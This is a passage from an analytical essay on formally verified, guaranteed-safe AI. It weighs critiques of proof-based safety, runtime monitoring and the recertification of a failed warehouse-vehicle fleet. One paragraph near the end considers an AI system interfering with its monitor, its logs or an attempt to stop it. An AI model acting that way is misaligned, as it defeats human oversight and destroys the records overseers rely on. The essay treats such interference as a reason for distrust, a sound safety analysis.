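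Repeated certification is safer than relying on a single proof forever, provided those conditions hold. It does not justify accepting a weaker proof at launch, because the first failure may be unrecoverable.

### Dickson's objections

Some critics doubt that there was ever a real guarantee to restore. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can establish results only about a rough approximation of the physical world. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for design errors, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land safely. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

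Dickson adds that the most serious AI threats involve people and living things, which are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm someone, he argues, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Researchers would also have to measure the body's starting state in more detail than anyone can. He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time.

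Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature is 20, and that bound may be enough for a safety proof. For the virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. A virus with no such protein could not infect anyone, so there would be no need to simulate a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that the wider defence she builds on it is beyond current abilities.

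This answers Dickson's claim that a guarantee needs a complete simulation, but engineers could still choose the wrong limits. The warehouse model was wrong even though it was inexact in the way Ammann recommends, allowing any braking of 5 m/s² or more.

Her other reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues also gave, is that every safety method relies on assumptions, as Boeing's did, and a world model makes them explicit. That helps investigators after a failure, but they can test only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and a model that leaves out forklifts has no assumption about forklifts to test.

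In a comment under Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems so that people can verify them. That is good advice for a warehouse, whose owner can change the floor plan, but no single developer can redesign the internet. Another commenter replies that programmers can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder even to state that the program will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the proof would have to describe every system the program might affect.

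Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that approaches based on specifying correct behaviour have fundamental limits. Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This result does not rule out proofs for particular systems that engineers have designed to be easy to verify.

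Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, replied to Ammann that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This objection works against anyone who presents a proof as an unconditional guarantee about the world, but it is much weaker against a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the condition still holds.

Dickson's strongest point is his question about how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. He concludes that physical guarantees need intensive and continuous inspection. The FAA's sensor tests on every returning 737 MAX are a practical example. A warehouse issuer should likewise require someone to confirm the software version and test the brakes on each vehicle before its new certificate takes effect.

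Ammann narrows the dispute by accepting that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. If an investigation traces a system's failure to a chatbot or to what particular people did, the engineers may have no correct model for returning the system to service.

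### When the system should stay out of service

An issuer should refuse a new certificate if the engineers can't prove the corrected theorem, or if no controller can meet the specification and the people responsible won't accept a weaker one. These cases are easy to decide because the issuer has no proven guarantee to certify.

The decision is harder when the diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose the investigators still can't tell whether the warehouse controller signalled late or the brakes took 0.5 s to engage. The fleet could return if the engineers reinstalled and checked the verified software and also kept a gap long enough for the slower brakes. It should not return if they have fixed only the cause they think is more likely.

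The severity of the next failure matters too. A trial with ten slow vehicles is reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a damaged shelf. If the next failure could kill thousands of people, the issuer can't use a trial to learn whether the correction worked. It should instead require a second safety argument that doesn't share the doubtful premises, and refuse the certificate if the developer has none.

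A second failure with the same kind of cause should end the use of that modelling method, even if the engineers can explain and correct both errors. After two failures, the earlier calculation leaves only about 1% confidence in the original failure rate. Another team could still build a new model using different tests.

If the AI system interfered with its monitor, its logs or an attempt to stop it, the investigators can no longer trust the recordings they used for their diagnosis. They would need independent records, such as camera footage, to establish what happened. If the AI could not reach the gate and backup, the operator might be able to replace the AI and keep the rest of the system, but if it could reach them, the issuer should treat every earlier period of apparently safe operation as unproven.

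A system that can't return to full service can sometimes still run under tighter limits. The warehouse backup has its own certificate for driving at 3 m/s, based on tests on an oily floor. If nobody can find a braking figure that holds at 10 m/s, the operator could run the fleet at the lower speed indefinitely, as long as that certificate remains valid. The operator would then have to decide whether vehicles that slow are worth keeping.
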